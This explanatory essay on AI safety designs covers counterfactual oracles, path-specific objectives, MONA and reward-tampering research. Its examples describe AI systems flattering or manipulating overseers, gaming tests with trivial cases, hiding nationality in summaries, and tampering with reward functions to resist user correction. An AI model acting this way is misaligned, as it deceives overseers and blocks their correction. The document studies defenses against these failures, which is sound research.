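If each step affected profit only through the next one, all three profits would be equal. They differ here because a missing message and a disbelieved forecast each also affect profit by a second path. So a designer who writes "as if nobody had been influenced" needs to specify which step the phrase refers to and check how earlier steps can still affect profit.

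### The counterfactual oracle

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposes a design in which the oracle's answer sometimes does go unread. As a worst case, the paper assumes that the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent and that at least one of its possible answers would persuade people to release it, after which it could collect the greatest possible reward. An ordinary reward-maximising oracle would give that answer. Switching the oracle off before anyone reads its answers would remove the incentive to manipulate people, but it would also remove any incentive to give useful answers.

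Their counterfactual oracle gets a reward only in an erasure event, which happens at random with a small probability. A question about a quantity F, such as a company's profit, goes through the following steps:

1. The oracle produces an answer o, which nobody has seen yet.
2. A random draw decides whether there is an erasure.
3. Without an erasure, the oracle receives a reward of 0 and shuts down. Only then do people see o.
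4. With an erasure, people never see o. An automated system waits until the value of F is known, compares it with o, and pays the reward.

Write E for the erasure event and I_E for an indicator that is 1 if it happens and 0 otherwise. The reward and its expected value are

```
R = I_E · S(F, o)
E[R] = P(E) · E[ S(F, o) | E ]
```

Here S is a proper scoring rule, meaning that the best answer under it is the expected value of F. The simplest example is the negative squared error, −(F − o)². Its expected value in an erasure is

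```
−Var(F | E) − (E[F | E] − o)²
```

The answer o cannot affect the variance or the expectation of F here, because nobody reads it. The second term is best when o = E[F | E], the expected value of F given an erasure. The factor P(E) scales the reward down without changing the best answer. The manipulative answer gets no extra reward, because people see it only in episodes where the reward is already fixed at 0. This assumes that the oracle can't influence the erasure mechanism or the automated scoring.

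Armstrong and O'Rourke also give a general family of scoring rules, S(F, o) = g(o) + (F − o)g′(o), where g is any strictly convex, differentiable function. If the expected value of F is m, the expected score is the value at m of the tangent to g at o. A strictly convex curve lies above each of its tangents except at the point of contact, so the expected score is highest when o = m.

The same construction can be used to ask the oracle for the most likely outcome and its probability. If g is also increasing, an oracle that names an outcome of probability p and reports p correctly has an expected score of g(p), so it does best by naming the most probable outcome. With g(p) = p², naming an outcome of probability 0.6 gives an expected score of 0.36, while naming one of probability 0.3 gives 0.09. The oracle can also answer several questions in one episode, with the sum of the scores as its reward.

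Under this design, people can ask only questions whose true answers the automated system can find out during an erasure. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking whether a medical treatment will work. The answer is informative only if someone tests the treatment whenever an erasure occurs, without having seen the oracle's opinion of it. The oracle also gets little feedback. If erasures occur in 1% of episodes, on average only one in every hundred of its answers is scored.

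### Why the erasure should be random

The oracle's best answer, E[F | E], is the expected value of F given that the answer was erased. The designer wants to know the expected value of F if we intervened to hide the answer. The two are equal when the erasure is triggered by an independent random draw.

In a structural causal model, the only cause of such an erasure is its own noise term, which is independent of all the others. Learning that an erasure happened therefore gives no information about the market or anything else that isn't downstream of the erasure. If a random draw hides 1% of the crisis-prone company's forecasts, at the same rate in crises and normal quarters, one hidden forecast in five falls in a crisis. The average profit in quarters with hidden forecasts is then 8.8, the same as under the intervention. Backtracking also gives 8.8 if it makes the smallest possible change,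 because a different result of the draw is enough to explain why the forecast went unread.

Now suppose the system erases 1% of forecasts in normal quarters but 4% in crises, perhaps because servers fail more often under heavy load. Half of all erasures then fall in crises, and the average profit given an erasure is 7. A well-trained oracle would answer 7, even though the average profit would be 8.8 if forecasts were hidden at random. The bias disappears if the oracle's input shows whether there is a crisis, because the oracle would then correctly answer 10 in normal quarters and 4 in crises. So the erasure may depend on things the oracle can see, but not on anything else that affects the outcome.

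The oracle also has to be unable to predict the draw. If its input revealed that no erasure was coming, every answer would earn 0 in that episode, and the reward would give the oracle no reason to prefer an accurate answer to a manipulative one, even though people read the answers that aren't erased. An erasure schedule that depends on the type of question can therefore satisfy the first condition and fail the second. For example, if the system never erases answers about elections, the reward gives the oracle no incentive to answer election questions one way rather than another.

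### Forecasts that confirm themselves

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the design on 26 fictional companies. When nobody sees the forecast, company number i makes a profit of 26 − i, so the profits run from 25 down to 0. When people do see it, the company makes 70% of the profit it would have made if nobody had seen the forecast, plus 60% of the forecast. The oracle was a neural network with one hidden layer of 128 neurons. Its input was a 26-number vector marking which company the question was about, and it learned only from erased episodes.

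As training went on, the squared error fell to zero in erased episodes but not in the others. The network had learned to predict the profits that companies would make without a forecast, but in the other episodes people were reading its forecasts.

For the company with an unread profit of 6, the correct answer for a counterfactual oracle is 6. Once people read that forecast, the company makes 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8. For any company, a perfect counterfactual oracle's forecast is too low by 30% of the unread profit once people read it. If people ask about all the companies equally often, the mean squared error in the read episodes is about 19.1, however long the training continues.

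A forecast p is self-confirming if it comes true once people have read it. For this company, that requires

```
p = 4.2 + 0.6p
```

which gives p = 10.5. An oracle that learned from read episodes could reach this number by repeated correction. It forecasts 6 and sees a profit of 7.8, then forecasts 7.8 and sees 8.88, then forecasts 8.88 and sees about 9.53, with the remaining gap to 10.5 shrinking by 40% each time. Nothing in this process requires the oracle to plan to influence the company.

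Both forecasts have drawbacks. The forecast of 10.5 is accurate for its readers, but it itself raised the profit by 4.5. The forecast of 6 gives the profit the company would make without it, but is wrong about what the company will make now. A reader who knows how people respond could correct the 6 to 7.8, but if others then act on 7.8, the profit changes again.

A designer might still prefer the counterfactual answer because a published forecast can make itself true. For example, a forecast that a bank will fail could start a run on it, while a forecast that it is sound could keep depositors calm. Either forecast would then come true, so rewarding the accuracy of published forecasts gives the oracle no reason to choose the harmless one. The counterfactual oracle forecasts what would happen without its answer, so its forecast is harmless if the bank is otherwise sound.

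Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, can only choose from a short list of answers that people consider safe. It has no erasures, and it is rewarded for what happens after people read its choice. Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend it for questions where publication doesn't change which answer is best. It would be a poor choice for predicting which of the 26 companies will make the most profit. Suppose that naming a company also publishes its unread profit as a forecast. The company with an unread profit of 20 would then make 26, more than the leader's 25. Any of the five companies with unread profits from 20 to 24 could come first just because the oracle named it.

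### What remains in the erased world

An erasure hides one answer from people, but they still know that someone asked the question, and they can usually tell that no answer came. Among the steps from sending a forecast to believing it, this is closest to the forecast never being sent. If a manager postpones an investment whenever no answer arrives, E[F | E] includes the effects of the delay. People have also read the oracle's earlier answers, and may have organised their work around getting a new one each quarter. The oracle therefore predicts what happens when its users go without one answer, which may differ from what would happen if they had never had an oracle.

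People might also respond to an erasure by asking a second oracle the same question. Armstrong and O'Rourke give a rule against this. If E₁ and E₂ are the erasures of the first and second oracle's answers, the designer wants to know E[F | E₁, E₂], the expected value of F when people read neither answer. But the first oracle gets its reward whenever E₁ occurs, so its best answer is E[F | E₁], which includes the likely case that people read the second answer.

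With the same company and an erasure probability of 1%, we can see how much this matters. If people ask no third oracle, the second one answers 6. People read this 99% of the time and the company makes 7.8, while in the remaining 1% it makes 6. The first oracle's best answer is therefore 0.99 × 7.8 + 0.01 × 6 ≈ 7.78. If people keep asking a new oracle after every erasure, the first oracle's best answer q satisfies

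```
q = 0.99 × (4.2 + 0.6q) + 0.01 × 6
```

so q is about 10.39, almost the self-confirming forecast. Each oracle in the chain gets its reward only when nobody reads its own answer, and yet the chain as a whole brings back the feedback that erasure was supposed to remove. The designer could reward the first oracle only when both answers are erased, and its best answer would then be 6 again. But with independent draws this happens once in 10,000 questions, and each further oracle makes it a hundred times rarer.

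The rule is harder to keep when different organisations run the oracles. A reader commenting on *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* (Dai, 2019) describes several groups that each build a counterfactual oracle for the same market, with separate random draws. When one group's system erases its answer, people can still read the others'. The reader worries that the oracles will learn from one another and make manipulative predictions.

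The company example supports at least part of this worry. Suppose two firms run such oracles, and when one firm erases its oracle's answer, the company still responds to the other firm's forecast in the usual way. If both oracles give the same forecast q, it has to satisfy the equation above, so both forecast about 10.39. Neither oracle gains anything from its own influence on the company, but each correctly predicts the other's influence. If the two firms shared one random draw, so that they always erased both answers together, both oracles would answer 6. Sharing a draw requires coordination between firms that may be competitors, and it doesn't cover human analysts or any predictor outside the arrangement.

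Whether the other forecasts are a flaw depends on the question. A firm that wants to remove only its own oracle's influence may accept a world where other forecasts continue as usual. Someone who wants to know what the company would make without any AI forecasts needs an erasure event that covers all of them.

### Erasure as a way of choosing training data

Dai's post argues that, for machine learning, the counterfactual oracle is a form of supervised learning, in which a system learns from examples labeled with correct answers. An erasure just means that the developers have selected the current episode for training. The label is the value of F that the automated system later records.

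On this view, the oracle learns from labels that its output could not affect, it continues to learn while in use, and a random draw selects the training episodes after it has answered. People may see the question while they produce the label, but not the oracle's output. Dai quotes Paul Christiano's argument that if the learner can't predict the draw, there can be no noticeable difference between its training cases and the cases where people use it. A system that behaves well in training should then also behave well in use.

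Random selection ensures that the oracle faces the same kinds of questions in training and in use, and cannot tell the two apart, but it doesn't ensure that the labels would be the same. In the 26-company experiment, the questions were identical in both kinds of episode, but one company's profit was 6 when the answer went unread and 7.8 when it was read.

Dai also thinks it is wrong or misleading for Armstrong and O'Rourke to call their designs safe. Training might produce a system that pursues something other than low error in the current episode, such as low error across many episodes. Such a system could benefit from influencing readers now if this made later questions easier. In the comments, Alex Turner objects that a physical machine computes the error, so its independence from the oracle is an assumption about hardware and security. Dai came to agree that the problem was harder than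 the post had suggested. Training would have to produce a system that reduces its error while reasoning as if it could not influence the label, even where it can.

### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio and coauthors have proposed a "Scientist AI", which would estimate probabilities without pursuing goals of its own. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), an early statement of the proposal, cites Armstrong and O'Rourke and suggests a similar question. A user could ask for the probability of an event, assuming that the AI's output is immediately deleted or that someone takes a particular protective measure.

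Scientist AI answers a hypothetical query about a deletion, so no erasure event has to occur. This avoids the need to hide real answers, but it also loses the feedback. The counterfactual oracle is scored in exactly the situation it has to predict, whereas Scientist AI has to use its general model of the world to work out what would follow a deletion. If the query is worded so that the system only conditions on a deletion, and outputs in its data tend to disappear during emergencies, its answer will describe an emergency.

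*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* identifies a related problem. If the imagined scenario contradicts the training data, the system is conditioning on an event of probability zero, so any answer is formally acceptable. As a precaution, a second instance of the AI can assess whether revealing the first one's answer would cause harm. This check affects only whether the answer is released, so the prediction still describes a world in which nobody reads it.

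In the newer version of the proposal, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) train their Predictor on a fixed set of data and never reward or select it for the consequences of its answers. They call this consequence-invariant training, and it doesn't rely on random erasures. The developers may not even choose between versions of the Predictor based on the errors each version makes after release. If they later observe what an answer led to, they can add this to the data for a future training run, but not for the current one.

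The Predictor can still forecast what its answers will do once people read them. Bengio and colleagues treat the released prediction as a variable under intervention, so one can ask what the company's profit would be under a given forecast. It is 7.8 under do(forecast = 6) and 10.5 under do(forecast = 10.5). Both queries assume that people read the forecast, which is the opposite of assuming that nobody does. A separate program, the Scaffold, decides what to release. If several forecasts would come true if released, as with the bank, it chooses among them by explicit criteria that people can audit, such as safety. If none would come true, it can release one that comes close.

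The safety check does use a reference world without an answer. Before releasing an answer, the system compares the predicted odds of harm if it answers with the odds if it abstains, and withholds the answer if the increase is too large. Abstaining can trigger a fallback policy, so this reference world includes whatever people do when no answer comes. It therefore resembles the unsent forecast more than the unread one.

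Bengio and colleagues state their safety guarantee for a single Predictor and leave interactions between several to future work. That work could examine cases like the two firms with separate oracles. If each firm's Predictor takes the other firm's forecast as given and its Scaffold looks for a forecast that will come true, the two systems could settle on a self-confirming forecast that neither Scaffold would have chosen alone.

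## Rewarding an agent as if the overseer had not been influenced

An erasure event does little harm when people can manage without one forecast. It is less suitable when people have to use the agent's output, because an unread report does nothing for the task. The designer of the report-writing agent wants to reward the report's real effect on the task and leave out only its effect on the overseer's opinion. In the small example model, the designer could do this by fixing the opinion at the value it would have after a plain report. The flattering report then scored 2 and the plain one scored 3. But that model had only one decision, with two arrows leading out of it. A recommender acts many times, and its effects on people change the results of its later actions, so its designer needs a general rule for which effects to count.

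### Two ways to hold a mediator still

The rule comes from the statistical study of mediators, the intermediate variables through which a cause can act. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2001) starts with questions about what a cause does apart from a mediator. A birth-control pill may cause thrombosis, for example, but it also prevents pregnancies, which raise the risk of thrombosis. Its total effect therefore depends on how likely its users were to become pregnant, while its direct effect does not. In a 1996 discrimination case, a US appeals court asked whether an employer would have acted in the same way if the employee had been of a different race and everything else had been the same. Questions like these hold the mediator fixed while the cause changes, but they sometimes leave open the value at which it is fixed.

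Pearl distinguishes two answers. The controlled direct effect sets the mediator to a constant that the analyst chooses. The natural direct effect sets it to the value it would have had, in this particular case, under a reference action. Write x* for the reference action, x for the new one, Z for the mediator and Y for the outcome:

```
controlled:  Y under do(X=x, Z=z)              −  Y under do(X=x*, Z=z)
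natural:     Y under do(X=x), Z set to Z_x*    −  Y under do(X=x*)
```

In Pearl's main example, a drug causes headaches, and patients take aspirin for them. A patient might take aspirin only when on the drug, and the drug might work for that patient only in combination with aspirin. If we hold aspirin at the level the patient would take without the drug, which is none, the drug does nothing, so the natural direct effect is zero. If we instead give the patient aspirin with or without the drug, the patient recovers only with the drug, so this controlled direct effect is not zero.

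The two effects are equal when the equations are linear, so the distinction didn't matter in the report model. There, flattery lowers the reward by one point whatever value we clamp the opinion to. If a well-disposed overseer also gave more credit for each point of quality, the size of the loss would depend on that value.

The natural effect requires more information than the controlled effect, because it depends on how much aspirin this patient would have taken without the drug. But unlike the controlled effect, the manufacturer can use it to find out whether the drug would still work if it no longer caused headaches. Patients would still take aspirin for headaches with other causes, so setting everyone's aspirin to one level would give the wrong answer. Setting "headache" to zero would also give the wrong answer, because it would remove those other headaches too. The manufacturer wants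 to switch off only the path from the drug to the headache and leave the rest of the model alone. A designer who wants to remove an agent's influence on its overseer, but keep the goodwill the overseer already had, needs the same kind of change.

### Sending the new action along some arrows only

Pearl extends this idea to any selection of arrows. The path-specific effect of a new action, relative to a default action, takes four steps to compute:

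1. Choose which arrows may carry the effect of the new action.
2. Run the model under the default action and record the value of every variable.
3. Run the model under the new action with the same noise. Where an arrow is on the permitted list, the equation at its end uses the newly computed value of the cause. Where it is not, the equation uses the recorded value.
4. Subtract the outcome of the default run from the outcome of the new one.

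In an example with invented numbers, X affects Z and W, Z affects W and Y, and W affects Y. All the noise terms are zero.

```
Z = 2X
W = X + 3Z
Y = 5Z + W
```

Changing X from 0 to 1 raises Z to 2, W to 7 and Y to 17. Now suppose we permit only the path X → Z → W → Y. Z still rises to 2. The equation for W uses the new Z but the old X, which gives 0 + 6 = 6. The equation for Y uses the new W but the old Z, which gives 0 + 6 = 6. The permitted path therefore accounts for 6 of the 17 points. Of the rest, 10 come through X → Z → Y and 1 comes through X → W → Y.

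In this calculation, W responds to the new value of Z and Y responds to the old one. The path runs through Z, so holding Z constant would not isolate it. Pearl therefore describes the method as deactivating paths instead of fixing variables. The clamp in the report model is a special case where we cut the only arrow into the opinion, and everything downstream uses the opinion's default value.

### Delicate and robust state

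Farquhar and colleagues apply path-specific effects to an agent that acts repeatedly. Their model divides the state of the world at each time step t into a delicate part Z_t and a robust part S_t. The agent observes both parts before it acts. Both parts and the action affect the next state and the reward.

The delicate part is, as before, hard to write a reward for and easy to harm by deliberate influence. The paper gives several reasons why a reward may be hard to write:

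- There may be no defensible ranking of the possible values, as with people's political views.
- Designers may believe in a ranking but be unable to state it precisely.
- The variable may be the physical machinery that pays the reward, so an agent that alters it can also avoid the penalty for doing so.
- The law may forbid the influence, as with the market price of an asset.
- The variable may be a performance measure that another system relies on, so the designers want the agent to leave it alone.

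An agent can gain from influencing Z even if its reward function leaves Z out, because Z can affect S, and the reward depends on S. For example, a recommender rewarded for the number of clicks can gain from changing its users' tastes.

The paper also requires the delicate state to be stable, meaning that behaviour not aimed at it is unlikely to harm it. Farquhar and colleagues compare such a state to a puzzle box, which comes apart under the right pressure in the right places but survives being used as a mallet. Their method removes only the agent's reason to aim at the delicate state, so the method's safety also depends on that state being stable.

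### The objective and its proof

The path-specific objective scores one action at a time. For the action at time t, the designer supplies a default action ā and a reduced diagram G′ that contains only the permitted arrows. The agent's later actions follow π, the policy it currently expects to use. This turns the later decisions into ordinary variables, leaving the action at time t as the only decision. The score for an action a is its path-specific effect on total utility U, relative to ā, along the arrows of G′.

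From time t onwards, G′ leaves out all arrows from an action or a robust state to a later delicate state. It keeps the arrows from each delicate state to the next, so opinions can still develop by themselves. It also keeps the arrows from delicate states to robust states and rewards.

Farquhar and colleagues prove two things about this objective. The reduced diagram admits no instrumental control incentive on any later delicate state, and the objective has a simple form:

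```
objective(a) = [U under a and then π, with Z set to Z_ā]  −  [U under ā and then π]
```

Here Z_ā is the whole sequence of delicate states that would have followed the default action with the same noise.

1. In G′, the only arrows into later delicate states come from earlier delicate states. No path leads from the action to any of them, so by the path criterion the diagram admits no control incentive on them.
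2. By Pearl's definition, the objective equals the total effect of a, relative to ā, in a modified model where every missing arrow supplies its default-action value.
3. In the modified model, the first delicate state after the action receives the same inputs and noise as it would under ā, so it has the same value. The next delicate state receives this value along with its other default inputs, so it also has its default value. By repeating the argument we find that the whole sequence equals Z_ā.
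4. All other variables respond to a and π as usual, and use Z_ā wherever they depend on the delicate state. The utility of a in the modified model is therefore the first bracket.
5. Under ā itself, the missing arrows supply the values they would have carried anyway. The modified model then gives the ordinary utility of ā, which is the second bracket. It is the same for every a, so subtracting it doesn't change which action is best.

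An agent that maximises the objective is thus optimal in the modified model. Control incentives are defined relative to the model in which the agent is optimal, so the diagram for identifying them is G′, even though the real environment still contains the influences that G′ leaves out.

The formula is easy to check in the report model, which has one step and no arrow from quality to opinion. With the plain report as the baseline, the objective gives the flattering report 2 − 3 = −1 and the plain report 3 − 3 = 0. Adding the constant 3 gives the earlier scores of 2 and 3.

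G′ has to leave out the arrows from the robust state as well as those from the action. Otherwise the agent could influence the opinion indirectly, by changing something in the robust state that the overseer reacts to. But an overseer may also think well of an agent because its reports are good. The objective excludes this effect too, so the agent gets no reward for trust it earns honestly.

In a post on reward and manipulation, Ward, Everitt and colleagues contrast path-specific objectives with impact penalties. An agent under an impact penalty tries to avoid influencing a user's preferences, while an agent with a path-specific objective tries neither to influence them nor to avoid influencing them.

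Farquhar and colleagues also show that several earlier proposals have roughly this form. One, by Everitt and colleagues, freezes a learned model of a user's preferences and uses it to compute the reward. Jessica Taylor's 2016 proposal, which mostly covers single decisions, has an agent maximise a quantity while ignoring its own effect through some channel. These proposals differ mainly in the value they give to the clamped variable.

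### A world that no course of action produces

For the flattering report, the first bracket in the formula describes a hybrid world that combines that report's quality of 2 with the plain report's opinion of 0. No report available to the agent would produce both.

Robins, Richardson and Shpitser (2020), in *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis*, call such quantities cross-world counterfactuals because they assign two different values to the same action, and point out that no experiment on the action and the mediator corresponds to one. Someone has to send the plain report to learn what this overseer would think after it, and can then no longer observe the same overseer without it.

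Robins and colleagues instead split the action into components that each act along different paths. They illustrate the problem with a hypothetical study of a drug for river blindness. Only people in the trial have access to a clinic that treats the drug's side effects. We might ask how well patients would see if they had access to the clinic but took the drug only if they would have taken it without that access. Knowing about the clinic could change their decision, so, as Robins and colleagues note, they would have to decide about the drug before learning about the clinic.

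The designer of the report-writing agent could try something similar by showing the overseer a plain report and sending the flattering one to the people who need it for the task. The evaluation would then combine the quality that results from the flattering report with the opinion the overseer forms from the plain one. This works only if the overseer and the users are different people. If they are the same, the designer has to calculate the hybrid world from a causal model. Farquhar and colleagues do this in simulation, where the equations are known, because real-world experiments generally can't determine such effects over several steps.

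### Barging past a person

The first test is a small problem in which an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. If the agent takes the long route, the ice cream melts and the agent gets a small reward. A person is standing on the short route, but the agent can push them into the river. The person's position is the delicate state.

| Action | Person on the path | Person in the river |
|---|---|---|
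| Take the long way | Reward 1, episode ends | Reward 1, episode ends |
| Take the short way | Nothing happens | Reward 10, episode ends |
| Barge | Person falls into the river, reward 0 | Person stays in the river, reward 0 |

A standard agent barges and then takes the short way, for a return of 10. The path-specific agent evaluates its actions with the person's position fixed at its current value. In this evaluation, barging does not move the person, so the short way remains blocked and the plan earns 0. The long way earns 1, so the agent takes it and gets an actual return of 1.

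The paper judges the two agents by an "oracle" return that subtracts 11 for barging. By this measure, the standard agent gets −1 and the path-specific agent gets 1. Neither agent trains on this penalty. Adding it to the training reward would be easy in this example, but the method is meant for cases where nobody can write down the right penalty.

In another version, the path-specific agent has a 10% chance of taking a random action at each step. Its average return is 1.43, and its average oracle return is 0.9. Sometimes the agent barges by accident, and at the next step the person is in the river. The clamp now holds the person's position there, so the short way earns 10 and the agent takes it.

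A rough calculation nearly reproduces these figures. Suppose that only the first action can go wrong, and that it is then equally likely to be barging or the short way. The average return is

```
0.9 × 1 + 0.05 × 1 + 0.05 × 10 = 1.45
```

and the average oracle return is 0.95 + 0.05 × (10 − 11) = 0.90. An agent that took the long way even after an accident would have an oracle return of 0.95 + 0.05 × (1 − 11) = 0.45. Farquhar and colleagues consider the adaptive behaviour desirable in many cases, because the agent responds to a change in the delicate state without having had a reason to cause it.

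The example also shows how narrow the objective is. It evaluates each action from the person's current position onwards, regardless of how the person ended up in the river. If the agent could pull the person out, the objective would not reward it for doing so, because the evaluation would still hold the person's position fixed in the river.

### Recommending articles

The second test uses a simulated recommender that David Krueger and two colleagues built in 2020. It has 10 types of user and 10 types of article. At each step, the system picks articles for a sample of users and gets a reward of 1 for each click. Users who click become more loyal, so they appear more often in later samples. The simulation assumes that all users become slightly more interested in whatever type of article the system shows them. Farquhar and colleagues treat these preferences as delicate and loyalty as robust,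 because they think a recommender may win loyal users through good service but shouldn't try to change their tastes.

Each recommender is a small neural network, and training runs for 2,000 steps in 20 parallel environments. Every 10 steps, copies of the best-scoring networks replace the worst. A network can therefore do well in this selection by making its users more predictable. Farquhar and colleagues compute the selection score with the preferences clamped, and they try three ways of setting the clamp:

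- the users' initial preferences;
- the preferences that users would have developed if the system had recommended articles at random, which the simulation can compute;
- preferences that follow a simple rule, under which each user's favourite type of article becomes slightly more preferred at every step.

Over 100 random seeds, all three reduced the drift in preferences by similar amounts compared with ordinary training. The random-recommendation clamp did slightly better than the others. Accuracy barely fell, loyalty changed about as quickly as before, and training took less than 15% longer.

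But preferences still drifted, because the simulated users come to like what they see, and an accurate recommender keeps showing them the same topics. Even a system that picked articles at random caused some drift. In the paper's terms, the preferences are not stable, so removing the incentive to change them isn't enough to protect them.

Krueger and colleagues had proposed a different remedy, which moves the recommenders to new environments so that they benefit less from having changed their users. In this experiment, the moves slowed learning at first, and drift was low. Later they improved accuracy, and drift increased.

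These are toy results from 2022. The barging problem has three actions, and the simulated preferences are numbers that the experimenters can read and reset. The experiments show that the objective removes a known incentive, given the right causal model. They don't test whether anyone could write such a model for real users, or whether people could agree on which parts of it are delicate.

### When influence is part of the job

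*Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) tests path-specific objectives on two signalling games. In the first, a defender is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise. It can defend or retreat, and an opponent sees this choice before deciding whether to attack. The defender earns 2 if the opponent doesn't attack. It also earns 1 for defending when strong or retreating when weak.

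With ordinary training, the defender always defends and the opponent attacks only defenders that retreat, so a weak defender passes for a strong one. The path-specific version cuts the arrow from the defender's choice to the opponent's decision during training, so only the bonus for the suitable action can affect what the defender learns. The defender then retreats when weak, which reveals its type. The average reward for this honest policy is 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8, only slightly below the deceptive policy's 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 2 = 2.9.

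In the second game, one player sees a number and sends a message to another, who bets on the number. The sender earns something when the bet is right, but in one round in ten it would earn more from a particular wrong bet. Because the sender's reward comes only through the bet, cutting the path from the message to the bet makes all messages equally good, and the sender learns nothing. Sahbane and colleagues also tested shielding, which accepts a new policy only if it passes an explicit check for deception. Shielding found the best honest policy in both games, but it needs a safe policy to start from and must check every possible situation, which may be impractical in larger problems.

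The second game resembles much of an assistant's ordinary work, where a report is useful partly because it changes what the overseer believes about the project. If the designer held all of the overseer's beliefs fixed, the agent would have no reason to inform the overseer of anything. Holding fixed only the overseer's opinion of the agent would avoid this, if the causal model can separate that opinion from the overseer's other beliefs.

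Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, raise a different objection. They place the proposal by Farquhar and colleagues in a class of objectives that evaluate outcomes using the preferences a person would have had without the AI. Such an objective can still favour harmful influence. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he isn't pursuing it. An AI assistant could motivate him to become one, but he would then hate being a poet. Without the assistant he would have kept his ambition, so an evaluation based on those preferences rewards the assistant for making him a poet and keeping him one, regardless of how miserable he becomes.

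The assistant in this case gains from the poetry, not from the change in the man's preferences that comes with it. Carroll and colleagues also point out that using this kind of objective means giving up on helping people improve their preferences beyond what would have happened anyway. For a tutor or a therapy chatbot, such help may be most of the benefit.

### Tests on language models

Ward and colleagues leave for further work extending path-specific objectives to multiple time steps and measuring how much they reduce manipulation in practice. The nearest experiments on language models test parts of the idea. *MONA*, which trains a model on immediate reward plus an overseer's approval, removes the paths through later rewards but not the path through the overseer's opinion.

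In one experiment with MONA, Google's language model Gemini 1.5 Flash first wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. The reward for the tests depended on whether they were correct, but not on how much of the problem they covered. The same reward rules applied at each step under MONA and ordinary reinforcement learning. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, which made the second step easy. The MONA version got less reward in training but wrote better code, as measured by separate high-quality tests.

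In another experiment, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then made a decision based on the rewritten text. In the invented data, nationality perfectly predicted the right decision. The ordinary model learned to hint at nationality through the tone of its rewrite, while the MONA model scored about as well as possible without that information. To check this, the experimenters changed only the nationality in the applications. The ordinary model's performance fell sharply, and the MONA model's hardly changed.

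MONA doesn't need a default action or a clamp value, because it cuts off all later rewards instead of holding one variable fixed. But the model can then no longer learn from the long-term results of its actions, so the overseer has to foresee them. According to the paper, MONA also can't solve sycophancy, where a model tells users what they want to hear in a single response.

A missing causal path can also return if approval depends on outcomes. In one variant of the loan experiment, the approval score came from letting a frozen model make the decision and seeing how it turned out. The trained model then went back to encoding nationality in its summaries. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) examines the general problem that MONA's guarantees may weaken as approval depends more on actual outcomes, until the method becomes ordinary reinforcement learning.

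Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Resist and Update*, use a clamp inside language models, but on the path from the user to the model. They want a model's answer to respond to evidence and not to a user's insistence. Their test problems state how reliable the user is, so the same disagreement counts as evidence in some cases and only as pressure in others. Under pressure alone, the 7-billion-parameter version of the open model Qwen2.5 changed its answer 77% of the time.

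Yang and Yeung's method runs the model twice. The first run uses a version of the prompt without the pressure but with all the evidence, and records the internal activity that carries the answer. The second run uses the real prompt, with that activity clamped towards the recorded value. In 300 test cases, the clamped model always resisted pressure and always updated on evidence. Yang and Yeung present this result as an upper bound, and the perfect score is not very surprising because the clamp comes close to copying over the answer to the cleaned-up prompt. A version that needs only one run resisted pressure 73% of the time and updated on evidence 97% of the time. The two-run method requires someone to separate pressure from evidence in the prompt, which is hard when a single sentence contains both.

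The clamp operates while the model is answering, whereas *Pressure, What Pressure?* (2026) changes how the model is trained. It first fine-tunes a model on answers given without pressure, then uses reinforcement learning with a reward that compares answers under pressure with those baselines. The reward also has to preserve the model's response to evidence. When Yang and Yeung trained a model only to resist pressure, it resisted even kinds of pressure it hadn't seen before, but its rate of updating on real evidence fell to 1%.

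## Which value the fixed variable is given

A designer who wants to hold an overseer's opinion at its uninfluenced value has to decide which opinion counts as uninfluenced. It could be the opinion the overseer held before the report arrived, the one they would have formed after a plain report, or the one they would hold if the agent had never existed.

Sometimes the choice of value makes no difference. In the report model, the reward is the sum of the opinion and the quality, so the plain report earns one point more whatever value we fix the opinion at. If we fix the opinion at 10, for example, the rewards are 13 and 12.

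The ranking of actions can change with the clamped value if the variable affects how much an action is worth. Suppose a recommender can show a user an article about chess or one about cooking. The user clicks on the cooking article with probability 0.5 and on the chess article with probability z, which measures their interest in chess. The cooking article ranks higher if we clamp z at 0.4, and the chess article ranks higher if we clamp it at 0.7. Most tastes affect the ranking in this way. The effect is strongest when the clamped variable is the agent's own reward function, because that determines the worth of every action.

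### Freezing the present value

The simplest option is to use the variable's current value. Farquhar and colleagues suggest this when the designers can record the value and expect it to change little. "Current" can mean at the start of deployment or at the moment of each decision, and the two readings have different problems.

Carroll and colleagues show how freezing a value at the start can go wrong. In their example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which would turn him into a conspiracy theorist. Bob now rates each exposure at −100, but as a conspiracy theorist he would rate it at 100. If the designer freezes Bob's present preferences, the system never shows him the theories. But if Bob already believed them when the designer recorded his preferences, the system keeps showing them. If he then lost interest, the system would revive it, because it still uses the frozen preferences.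 Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Recording Bob's preferences again from time to time may not help, since by then he may ask for more of the same.

The best-studied case of a value frozen at each decision is a reward function that can change while the agent is running. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) uses the example of a small grid on which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want diamonds, but the agent's reward function initially rewards rocks. If the agent visits the user's square, the user corrects the reward function. The agent can also change the function without the user, by standing on two other squares. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent changes it so that both objects earn a reward, and then collects both.

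A "current-RF" agent instead scores every future it imagines with the reward function it has at the moment of deciding. One might expect such an agent to have no interest in its later reward functions, but this depends on what it assumes about its own later actions:

- If the agent predicts that it will later follow whatever reward function it then has, it has a reason to protect the present one. It avoids the user and gathers rocks.
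- If it plans as if it would always follow the present reward function, a later change makes no difference to its plans. It doesn't avoid the user, so the user corrects it and it gathers diamonds.

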